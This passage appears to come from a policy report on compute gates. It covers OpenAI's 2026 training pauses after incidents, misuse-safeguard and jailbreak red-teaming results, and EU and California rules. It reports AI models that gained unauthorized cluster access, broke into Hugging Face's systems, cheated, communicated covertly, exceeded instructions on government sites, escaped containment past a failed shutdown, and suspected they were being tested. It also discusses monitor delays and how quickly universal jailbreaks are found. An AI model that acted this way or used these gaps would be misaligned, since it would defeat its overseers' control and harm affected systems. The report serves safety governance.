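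OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. One of its teams had seen early signs in late May, at least seven weeks before a security alert on July 19 led to a full investigation. By then Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but they were not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has installed since would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it had learned from the incident, and they may do worse against misbehavior that nobody has seen before.

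Arguments for weight security usually start with an attacker outside the company, but a model in training is already inside, and its abilities grow after a reviewer approves the run. Approval therefore needs to come with monitoring throughout the run and someone who can stop it. The model may also attack the protections themselves. The Preparedness Framework had warned that a model able to get around isolation or monitoring could leave OpenAI unable to track and reduce every other risk. In July, the models gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, access that would also help someone trying to steal weights.

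Some defenses work against both weight theft and a misaligned model. The isolated network in the draft SL5 standard and a hardware limit on outgoing data would each make it harder for a thief to steal the weights and for a model to escape. Screening employees addresses only theft, while training a model to respect its instructions addresses only misalignment.

The incident also revealed a problem with capability tests. To find out how dangerous a model could be, OpenAI tests a version that rarely refuses, and in July it ran the tests with fewer safeguards than customers' models have. The model is therefore least restrained when testers ask it to attack something. A developer needs strong isolation to test safely, even before it knows how dangerous the model is, so a gate has to cover the tests as well as the training.

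### From August 7 to September 1

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed the affected work case by case. Some jobs resumed fairly quickly under tighter controls, while others needed further changes.

Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the July incident, did so well in tests that on August 6 OpenAI concluded it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. OpenAI announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused all work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

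OpenAI continued the work that met the controls, although the framework seems to require a stricter pause. Until a standard exists, its section on further development requires OpenAI to halt work on models it forecasts will become Critical. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet found Astra to be Critical and was defining the controls as it went. Continuing may also have been the right practical choice, since some of the work was needed to test the protections. But OpenAI made that decision itself, and the framework was too vague to establish whether it was allowed.

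On August 18, OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned RL run was still on hold. The two-week pause seems to have ended by then, because OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) places it after the July incident and the Associated Press dates its start to July. The hold on the largest run is therefore more interesting for a compute gate, because OpenAI announced it before deciding when it would end.

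The hold lasted until August 28, when OpenAI restarted the run for future versions of Astra. Two days earlier, in its account of the July incident, OpenAI had still described the run as on hold. It disclosed the restart four days afterward, on September 1, in the same post that told the public it had rated Astra as Critical, its first model at that level, and judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

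### Why OpenAI stopped

OpenAI's explanations for the new safeguards seem to conflict. The company told reporters on August 18 that they were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026). But Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident* quotes Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of research, as saying that everything the company was doing was "intended to prevent something like Hugging Face from happening again". Both statements may be true if the incident added urgency to plans OpenAI already had.

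OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, spoke of an urgent need to raise standards and prepare for other developers to reach the same point, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In an interview reproduced by Zvi Mowshowitz, chief executive Sam Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment" and that it was a good time to slow down. Mowshowitz thinks misalignment may have been the main reason for such a forceful response.

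How to turn the pause into a rule depends on why OpenAI stopped training. If it stopped because Astra was too good at cyberattacks, a capability threshold would cover the next such case. If it stopped because its models were misbehaving, that threshold could miss a less capable model that behaves worse. The model behind most of the July activity was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High but not Critical, so a rule that applied only at Critical capability would probably not have covered the July model.

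### What had to be in place before the restart

OpenAI set out its new requirements across several posts in August. They combine protections against the model with a few against thieves.

| Protection | What OpenAI required |
|---|---|
| Isolation | Stronger sandboxes, the sealed-off virtual computers in which a model acts, for any code that a model writes and for software that its output could compromise |
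| Network controls | Barriers between higher-risk work and the internet, designed so that one breach is not enough to reach the internet or other internal networks |
| Weight protection | Stronger protection and encryption of the weights, with tighter control of access |
| Monitoring | Automated monitoring of RL training and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and of any use of Astra with tools |
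| Evidence of alignment | Smaller training runs and tests to see how the model behaves, and more training against cheating and unauthorized actions |

The monitoring works in stages. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's reasoning and actions in full. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system surfacing a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A model could therefore continue for about an hour after the system surfaces a concern. That delay would have been short enough in July, when the misbehavior went on for weeks, but it may be too long for a model that can complete an attack in minutes.

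OpenAI disclosed the least about weight protection. It has not said in its posts which attackers the new measures should stop, who can still copy the weights, or how the measures compare with RAND's security levels. OpenAI could name a target level without helping an attacker. Outsiders cannot tell how much OpenAI's security against theft improved before the run restarted.

The evidence of alignment is also hard to assess, because some bad behavior may appear only later in a longer run. OpenAI planned to validate its safeguards in smaller runs before starting the largest one, which is a sensible way to limit damage but could miss such behavior. When OpenAI investigated the July incident, it found that complex cheating and unauthorized communication between models had both become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, so a shorter run could have looked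 reassuring. OpenAI published good results for Astra, but it did not say what results it required from the smaller runs before the largest one could start.

### What the protections cost

OpenAI estimates that monitoring inference (running a model, as opposed to adjusting its weights) adds roughly 20 percent to the compute required, though the figure varies substantially between kinds of work. RL training uses a lot of inference because the model has to attempt each task before it can earn a reward.

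With a fixed supply of chips, a 20 percent overhead means a developer can do about 17 percent less of the monitored work. If effective compute at the leading developers grows fifteenfold a year, as RAND's researchers estimate, this is equivalent to being about 25 days behind. That delay matters, but a leading developer could accept it indefinitely and remain competitive.

The cost of the delays is harder to estimate. On August 18, a significant number of Astra jobs were still waiting to move to the new environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, which suggests that the pause had delayed some safety research too. It also reassigned staff from other work to security, safety and alignment. The company reported great cost and delays to its research but gave no dollar figure.

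If the hold on the largest run began when OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident on July 21, it lasted about five and a half weeks. At the same growth rate, a competitor that kept going would have gained about a third in effective compute. OpenAI probably lost no more than that, since it continued smaller training runs in the meantime. This supports the view that a leading developer can pause for weeks without its competitors' agreement and not fall too far behind.

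OpenAI mostly needed to change software, networks and working practices, which its own engineers could do in weeks. It did not have to wait for a new kind of chip or for hundreds of people to pass government vetting, as a developer facing stricter conditions might.

### How well it worked as a gate

OpenAI paused a large training run and restarted it only after the new protection requirements were in place. The protections came in the right order, with the training environment secured before the run and the remaining misuse safeguards due by Astra's release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk. Anthropic had promised to pause in such circumstances but withdrew the promise before it was tested.

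But OpenAI wrote the criteria during the pause. With its largest training run on hold, it had a strong incentive to choose requirements it could meet soon, and nobody can check whether it dropped a harder one. OpenAI had to improvise to some extent, because the July incident revealed weaknesses it had not foreseen. However, it had known since April 2025 that it would need a Critical standard, and 16 months later it still had not published one.

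OpenAI also judged its own readiness to restart the run. The security company CrowdStrike advised on the investigation of the July incident, and METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, published an independent report on the models' behavior. OpenAI planned to have government agencies and safety organizations test Astra's abilities. But none of these organizations had to confirm that the new controls worked before the run restarted.

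Not For Private Gain (2026), a critical report on OpenAI's restructuring, questions how quickly the company resumed training and testing the same models after only partial fixes. It notes that state attorneys general had obtained commitments from OpenAI about this kind of decision, which falls in the narrow area where the nonprofit behind the company kept full control. The criticism is strongest for early July, when OpenAI resumed the cyber tests after fixing some of the weaknesses its models were exploiting, but before it understood how far the problem went. The restart on August 28 followed much more work, although outsiders still had to rely on OpenAI's own account of the result.

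It was also unclear who inside the company would make such judgments. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) cited a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had divided its Preparedness team's work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said the leaders for each risk area all reported to its head of safety. Either arrangement could work, but a compute gate needs a reviewer who does not answer to the people running the training.

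The response from Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, supports the case for a common rule. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its own safeguards prevented the misbehavior that might call for such a pause. It added that neither company was stopping and that the industry now used the milder word "pacing". Two weeks later, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that Anthropic had paused some training too. A voluntary pause may therefore influence competitors, as Williams and Freund had argued, although Anthropic also had its own incidents to worry about.

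### The second pause

OpenAI stopped training again within a month of the restart. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the company paused training of its latest models on September 25, hours after disclosing that agents searching US government websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. In one case, the agents found keys that gave access to government data, though they collected only public information. In another, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere.

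These cases are weak evidence against the August controls because they took place during the summer, and some may have happened before the controls existed. A more serious event came on September 20, about three weeks after the large run restarted. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in its network filtering, and the shutdown mechanism failed. In its incident report, OpenAI links the second pause to this escape.

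The August network controls should have prevented this escape. OpenAI had designed them to survive a single breach and had tested them before the restart. The escape suggests that the tests missed at least one route a model could find, and that OpenAI could not rely on stopping a model once it was out. An outside reviewer might also have missed the gap, but could have insisted that OpenAI rehearse the shutdown, which is much easier to test than the absence of every weakness.

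The second pause also shows how a condition on training can still work after it has wrongly allowed a run to proceed. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and it expected to pause again as new problems emerged. The government did not press for a pause, and President Trump told reporters the same week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

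### What OpenAI has required since

On September 28, three days after the second pause began, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines that come closer to a compute gate than anything in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally the documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration and concedes that AI cannot yet match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power.

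*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. The team responsible for a run argues that its alignment training, isolation and monitoring are adequate. Another employee then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the team must answer. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff do not acknowledge a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If someone discovers a flaw that undermines the safety case, OpenAI must be ready to pause every run that relies on that case.

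The guidelines fix some of the weaknesses of August. The safety case has to exist before a run starts or continues, and a missed alert now stops the work instead of letting it continue. Auditors would also get enough access to check the claims. But the people with a veto all work for OpenAI, and the guidelines were still being put into practice when OpenAI published them. They apply only from RL onward, so they would not prevent the theft of a model at the end of pre-training. The safety case's three technical areas also do not include security against outside thieves.

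OpenAI announced on October 23 that it had resumed training, four weeks after the second pause began. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the company had tightened security and barred internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says that the company now trains and tests its frontier models offline and has used its strongest models to look for ways out. Working offline is a more robust response than adding more filters to a connection that models had already misused. It also resembles the network without outside connections in the draft SL5 standard, though OpenAI adopted it mainly to stop models from getting out.

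On November 18, OpenAI set out further controls in *Managing frontier AI risk*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that the company now monitors all internal use of models with tools, having concluded that isolation alone could not contain highly capable ones. If a monitor detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the work stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. That figure is not directly comparable with the hour allowed in August, most of which was for detecting a problem and deciding what to do. The ability to halt output does address the failure of September 20, provided that the mechanism works when a model is trying to get around it.

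In early November, OpenAI also announced that the security research firm Cathedral would help it attack its own defenses, using OpenAI's models. This should find weaknesses that OpenAI's staff overlook, but Cathedral has no power to delay a training run.

OpenAI had apparently not published its promised revision of the Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. Version 2 still seems to be in force, and it requires a halt until a Critical standard exists, even though OpenAI has since released a Critical model. A separate Frontier Governance Framework, published in May (OpenAI, 2026), explains how the company meets new legal requirements and leaves the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. OpenAI's requirements for starting a large training run are therefore scattered across blog posts and guidelines that it can change at any time.

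On November 30, OpenAI proposed that all developers accept a similar condition. They would have to show adequate safeguards at shared thresholds before going further (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). OpenAI argued that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground, and said its own pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. It suggested that the first check should cover how well people can monitor a model, and that measures of how well a model predicts text could help show when a threshold has been reached. The proposal did not specify the first threshold or the evidence a developer would need to pass it.

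## Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests of misuse safeguards

OpenAI's proposal of November 30 would require developers to show that their safeguards are adequate, but developers have not agreed on what evidence would show this for misuse safeguards. The usual evidence comes from red-teaming, in which a developer has people or other models seek dangerous help from its model and reports how often they succeed. Such a test can show that one version is harder to defeat than the last. To show that the safeguards are adequate, testers with at least the skill of the people the developer is worried about have to attack the complete system that customers will use. Someone then has to work out how much harm could still get through.

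### What each layer can stop

Developers combine several safeguards so that an attacker who gets past one still faces the others. The most basic is to train the model, during post-training, to refuse dangerous requests, including disguised ones. This stops most people who simply ask, and it costs almost nothing to run. But the model has little information beyond the conversation, so it often cannot distinguish a user who wants to repair a software flaw from one who wants to exploit it. Someone who steals the weights can also train the model to stop refusing.

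Classifiers check a model's inputs and outputs separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fast classifier that picks out conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. A slower model then reasons about whether the answer is dangerous, and can block it. In higher-risk uses, another classifier reads Astra's internal activity and pauses the answer while a second check runs. For biology, OpenAI trains the refusals separately from the classifiers, so a trick that defeats one is less likely to defeat the other.

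Classifiers can't cleanly separate harmful cybersecurity requests from legitimate ones. For its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic tries to block plainly criminal work such as ransomware, and also high-risk work such as writing exploits, which security professionals do every day. It also blocks many low-risk requests, because it wants to allow only those that look very clearly safe. According to Anthropic, when the classifiers flag a cyber request, an older and weaker model answers instead, so a false alarm inconveniences the user less.

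Access tiers deal with this by reserving the riskiest work for users the developer has vetted. Approved security teams can use Astra through a program called Daybreak Blue. On test tasks that called for a proof-of-concept exploit, a working demonstration that someone could abuse a software flaw, Astra completed 2.4 percent with ordinary access and 92 percent with Daybreak Blue. A criminal who takes over a vetted account would get much of the same help, while honest users without approval would not. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would prevent some legitimate work on fixing vulnerabilities.

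Account monitoring looks for patterns across many conversations, since each step of a harmful project may look acceptable on its own. OpenAI can tighten the restrictions on a suspicious account or close it. The company calls this a coarse tool, because people doing valuable defensive work can look suspicious too. Monitoring also takes time, so it works best against projects that last for weeks.

Rapid response limits how long a known bypass stays useful. OpenAI reproduces reported bypasses, fixes them and tests again. Anthropic has drafted a scale for deciding which ones are most urgent, based on how much more a bypass lets an attacker do than existing tools do, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. A response team cannot fix a bypass that nobody reports or undo an attack that has already finished.

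### Anthropic's classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained classifiers on examples that a model had generated from written rules about what to allow and what to block. They invited 405 people to try to get a prototype to answer ten questions about CBRN weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One apparent success came from a fault in the surrounding software that a test of the classifiers alone would have missed. The software briefly kept showing text after a classifier had flagged it.

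The prototype refused many more requests than later versions, so Sharma and colleagues also built a more practical version and ran automated tests on it. It refused over 95 percent of attempts to get past it, compared with 14 percent for the model without classifiers. It also refused an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary customer traffic and added 23.7 percent to the compute needed to run the model. The human testers attacked only the prototype, so their 3,000 hours of testing are weaker evidence about the version that customers could have used.

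A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported weaknesses in the previous design and tested three replacements. In the final one, a detector that uses very little compute monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation. It passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to a separate classifier, which evaluates the question and the answer together. Cunningham and colleagues counted a bypass as high-risk if it produced answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on more than five of eight CBRN questions.

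| Design | Attempts | High-risk bypasses | Bypasses per 100,000 attempts | Customer traffic refused | Compute cost (previous design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous design | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Cheap detector, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

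Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design. The only high-risk bypass took 30 hours to find, and nobody got useful answers to all eight questions.

The fall in bypasses may not reflect a better design. If the final design were no better than the previous one, testers would have found an average of about 3.7 high-risk bypasses in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12 percent of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and the payments partway through the series. Experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the design that uses a small and a larger classifier, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

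The fall in cost is much better established. It matters for readiness because a developer is more likely to keep a cheap safeguard running on all its traffic.

Attacks that get past a classifier may also make the model perform worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions under two kinds of attack, and its accuracy fell from 74 percent to 32 percent under one and 49 percent under the other. They do not find this very reassuring, because the large difference suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

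Good test results can quickly become outdated, as they did for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. SC Media reported that automated attackers succeeded in 5.4 percent of attempts at mostly simple cyber tasks with Fable 5 and 56.6 percent with Claude Opus 4.8. Participants in a public bounty spent about 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak and only two that worked on specific tasks. But a bypass then led to a 19-day suspension of the model, which ended on July 1, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026).

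### OpenAI's cyber safeguards for Astra

When OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release in September 2026, it cited Astra's 91.5 percent refusal rate on a set of cyber jailbreak tests (95 percent confidence range 88.4 to 94.4). GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent of the requests (53.9 to 64.1). The ranges are far apart, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The comparison favors Astra, however, because attacker models wrote the prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, and OpenAI expected those models to do badly. Half of the prompts came from an attacker model that had played no part in Astra's training. This makes it less likely that Astra had only learned to recognize familiar attacks, but it does not show how Astra would do against attacks designed for it.

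The figure also covers only one layer of safeguards, because OpenAI tested the model without the classifiers that guard it in use. In the same series of tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8 percent of high-risk biological requests and Astra refused 97.3 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate does not measure how often customers received biological weapons advice, because its classifiers were meant to catch what the model failed to refuse.

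OpenAI's tests of the whole system are more relevant to readiness. In one part, automated attackers used about 200,000 GPU-hours of Astra's own computing time. They found new bypasses that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four private red-teaming companies found nothing that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious bypass. OpenAI's own testers could often see the model's reasoning and the safeguard rules, and the companies could see which layer had blocked them. Ordinary attackers have neither advantage, which makes the results more convincing. OpenAI still considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model of this kind, and it aims to make them hard to find.

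A refusal rate should also be read alongside the share of harmless requests a model allows, because a model that refused everything would score 100 percent. OpenAI suspects that GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model that refused 87.5 percent of the cyber attacks, owes some of its high scores to a general tendency to refuse. SecureBio, an outside organization, measured both rates for biology. With safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9 percent of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the share of harmless requests it allowed fell from 99 to 95.3 percent.

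### Why these figures are not probabilities of harm

The figures of 8.5 percent for Astra and one in 198,000 for Claude are the shares of testers' attempts that succeeded. They don't measure an attacker's chance of success. OpenAI chose difficult prompts, so its figure overstates how often refusals fail in ordinary use. Anthropic's total includes all the unsuccessful messages that testers sent while they were still experimenting, which makes a bypass look extremely rare, even though one tester needed only 30 hours to find one.

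Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success, as they do for theft. Ten independent attacks with an 8.5 percent chance each would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once, though repeated failures may get the account closed. The actual figure could be higher or lower, depending on the attacker's skill and on safeguard layers that the test left out.

An attacker who bypasses the safeguards still has to turn the answers into a working weapon or intrusion, and might have managed some of that without the model. Total harm also depends on how many people try and how much damage each success does, and a refusal rate measures none of these factors.

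In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated what an attacker using its automated tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. For xAI's Grok 4.5, the estimate was $58 across all fields and $24 for cybersecurity alone. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

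GPT-5.6 Sol was therefore one of the two strongest of the four, although it had failed OpenAI's biological tests almost completely when it relied on refusals alone. FAR.AI warns that the result is "not a certificate of safety", since the headline figures assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, a skilled attacker found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The spread in prices is also a reason for a common rule, as with weight security, because someone Claude refuses can go to a model with weaker safeguards.

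### How long safeguards hold against experts

The UK AI Security Institute tests safeguards with its own specialists. In its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, it reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, though they were taking longer to find in some models. The expert time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse increased 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The leader of the institute's red team put the times at roughly ten minutes and seven hours (Davies 2025, *State of Jailbreaks*). Davies also reported that getting other harmful content from the same kind of system could take only ten minutes.

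More recent results do not show a further rise. In spring 2026, UK AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, The Decoder reported. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including tasks with many steps. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives a similar time for what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot, probably from the same test. Neither six hours for cybersecurity nor seven for biology is long for a criminal group, though the two figures are not directly comparable. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated method that finds universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems, so attackers may come to need less skilled labor.

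These times may be shorter than an outsider would need. For earlier tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes, versions of the model without some of its restrictions, and access to the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off some protections so that UK AISI could examine others separately. An attacker without this help would probably take longer and might lose several accounts. But once one attacker succeeds and publishes the method, others can use it.

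OpenAI updated its safeguards after the GPT-5.5 test, but UK AISI could not check the final version because the deployed system had a configuration problem. A reviewer who accepted the update as proof of readiness would have been relying on OpenAI's word. Approval should require repeating the test on the exact version that customers will use.

### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

Whether six hours is enough depends on what an attacker could do afterward. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes safety cases based on a model lacking a dangerous ability from those based on protections. A developer whose model has the ability needs the second kind, so it needs to know how much its protections reduce the danger.

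Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose a way to calculate it. Their example concerns novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spend at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer proceeds as follows:

1. Experts write a set of requests that such a person would need the model to answer.
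2. Red-teamers try to get useful answers past the safeguards. The developer records how much time each needs for one answer, two answers and so on, and grades each answer against an unguarded model's.
3. The developer adds time for account bans, which a separate team measures by trying to regain access.
4. Experts estimate how likely a novice is to succeed after a given amount of work, both without AI and with an unguarded model.
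5. The developer combines these to find the chance of success with the guarded model, and from that the extra harm per year.
6. If the extra harm is below a threshold set in advance, the developer may deploy the model.

The main idea is that safeguards slow attackers down. Suppose a person makes *Q* requests a day with an unguarded model, and getting *r* requests past the safeguards takes *E*(*r*) extra days. The person then needs *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days to do what would take *r*/*Q* days with the unguarded model. Some people will give up before then. Yearly risk is the number of attempts per year, times the damage from a success, times the average chance of success across everyone who tries. The harm the model adds is this risk minus the risk in a world without the model.

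Suppose that 20 novices a year attempt a certain attack, and that each success would cause $10 billion in damage. Work that takes 30 days with the unguarded model takes 100 days with the safeguards, and work that takes 100 days takes 300. The chances of success below are also invented.

| Time the person will spend | Attempts per year | Success without AI | Success with unguarded model | Success with guarded model |
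|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 16 | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 100 days | 3 | 0.1% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 300 days | 1 | 1% | 20% | 5% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.013 | 0.43 | 0.065 |

The unguarded model would add 0.417 successes a year, or about $4.2 billion in expected damage. The guarded model would add 0.052, or $520 million. If the threshold is $1 billion a year, the developer may deploy the model with its safeguards but not without them.

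The answer depends heavily on figures that nobody knows well. With 50 attempts a year in the same proportions, the guarded model would add $1.3 billion and fail, even with the same safeguards. Clymer and colleagues say they use a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They recommend cautious estimates, but warn that too much caution would produce false alarms and burden developers unnecessarily.

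According to this method, GPT-5.5's safeguards would barely reduce the risk from anyone as skilled as UK AISI's experts, because the six hours needed to find a bypass would add little to an attempt that lasts 100 days. A novice might need months to find the same bypass, in which case the safeguards would be valuable until someone published it.

For this reason, Clymer and colleagues want red-teaming to continue after release, with testers also looking for bypasses that other people have found. The developer would fix any dangerous weakness within a month, restricting access if necessary. In their simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless, but the yearly risk takes about three months to exceed the threshold because novices work slowly. A month is therefore quick enough in that example, but it would be far too slow for attacks that take days, which they leave as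 an open problem. OpenAI's experts watched Astra build a working attack on a browser in 29 hours, which suggests that some of the cyber risk comes from attacks this fast.

The method also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Clymer and colleagues considered this a safe assumption in 2025. It is less safe now because OpenAI has found signs that Astra sometimes suspects it is being tested. These signs appeared in the model's written reasoning in 8.8 percent of a set of simulated coding tasks. The tasks did not concern misuse, and suspicion need not change behavior, but a current safety case would have to address the possibility that it does.

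### Proving readiness before the model exists

A reviewer has to approve a training run before the model exists, which limits what these tests can contribute. The problem is smaller for safeguards that are mostly separate from the model. A reviewer can already check how a developer vets its users, whether it notices a planted bypass, and how long it takes to fix one. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers practice such responses before deployment.

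The next model's trained refusals do not exist yet, and neither do the classifiers that read its internal activity, because OpenAI has to train those separately for each model. Anthropic's design that uses the least compute has the same limitation, because its detector reads the internal activity of the particular model it monitors. The methods that brought classifiers' compute use down to a practical level in 2026 have therefore also made classifiers harder to test in advance.

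Developers could instead test the safeguards on the current model and assume that the results carry over to the next model. Some evidence supports this assumption when the classifier is a separate program. Cunningham and colleagues compared designs that guarded different Claude models, because earlier work had found that a system's resistance to attack depends mainly on the classifier. Davies found only a weak link between how capable a model is and how well it resists jailbreaks, so a reviewer cannot assume that the next model will be either harder or easier to attack. The larger uncertainty is what the safeguards will have to stop. The next model may be able to help with attacks that the current test requests don't cover, and it may remain dangerous even after a bypass has made it less accurate. Developers can partly prepare for new abilities. OpenAI has no model with Critical biological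 capability, but it is already writing four scenarios for one, with advice from 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists.

Another substitute is to approve training and deployment separately. Before training, the reviewer would require strong weight security, good results on the current model and a credible plan for the new safeguards. After training, red-teamers would attack the finished model, and the reviewer would decide whether anyone may use it. OpenAI did something similar when it ended its training pause in August, since it could not yet test the safeguards of the models that the restarted run would produce.

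This leaves open what happens if the safeguards fail the second review. The developer would own an expensive model that it is not allowed to use, and would be under great pressure to get the decision changed. The weights would remain worth stealing for as long as the developer kept them. The first approval should state what the developer will do if the safeguards fail, such as restricting the model to a few vetted users or deleting it. The second review also has to come before internal use.

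A reviewer could also require a margin, meaning that the current safeguards must be better than the current model needs. In the worked example, the guarded model adds $520 million of expected damage against a limit of $1 billion, so the next model could be almost twice as dangerous before it exceeded the limit. The size of the margin is hard to choose. A factor of two looks small when the time needed to defeat safeguards can change 40-fold in six months, and Anthropic has already abandoned one fixed margin, its sixfold buffer in scale. Wide margins can also block harmless work, as Fable 5's classifiers did.

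A gate should probably use separate approvals, because they are the only one of these options that ends with a test of the actual model. Results on the current model and a margin are better suited to the first decision, where they can at least identify developers who are clearly not ready. If experts can still defeat a developer's current safeguards in six hours, the developer needs to explain in its plan for the next model what will be different.

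## The EU code of practice and California's SB 53

Developers have made most of their promises about security and safeguards in policies they can rewrite, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Two laws now attach penalties to some of the same promises. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce the risks, and a code of practice under the Act asks them to decide whether the risks are acceptable before continuing development. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights. Neither law requires developers to get approval before starting a larger training run.

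### How the EU code makes development conditional

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are frontier models that could cause large-scale harm. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Independent experts wrote the code of practice to spell out what the duties mean in practice. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code appeared on July 10, 2025, and is voluntary. Developers that sign can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show compliance in another way.

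The part of the code that matters for a compute gate is the *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute hosts. A developer that signs it agrees to the following procedure:

1. It writes a framework that divides each major risk into measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do.
2. It describes the safety and security measures that each tier would need, and estimates when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far.
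3. During development, it runs quick tests at points it chooses, for example after a certain time or amount of training compute.
4. Before putting the model on the EU market, it carries out a full assessment. This must cover CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model.
5. It decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin in case tests missed an ability or someone gets around the protections.
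6. It continues to develop, sell or use the model only if the risk is acceptable. If it is not, or foreseeably soon won't be, the developer must first take measures to make it acceptable and then assess it again.

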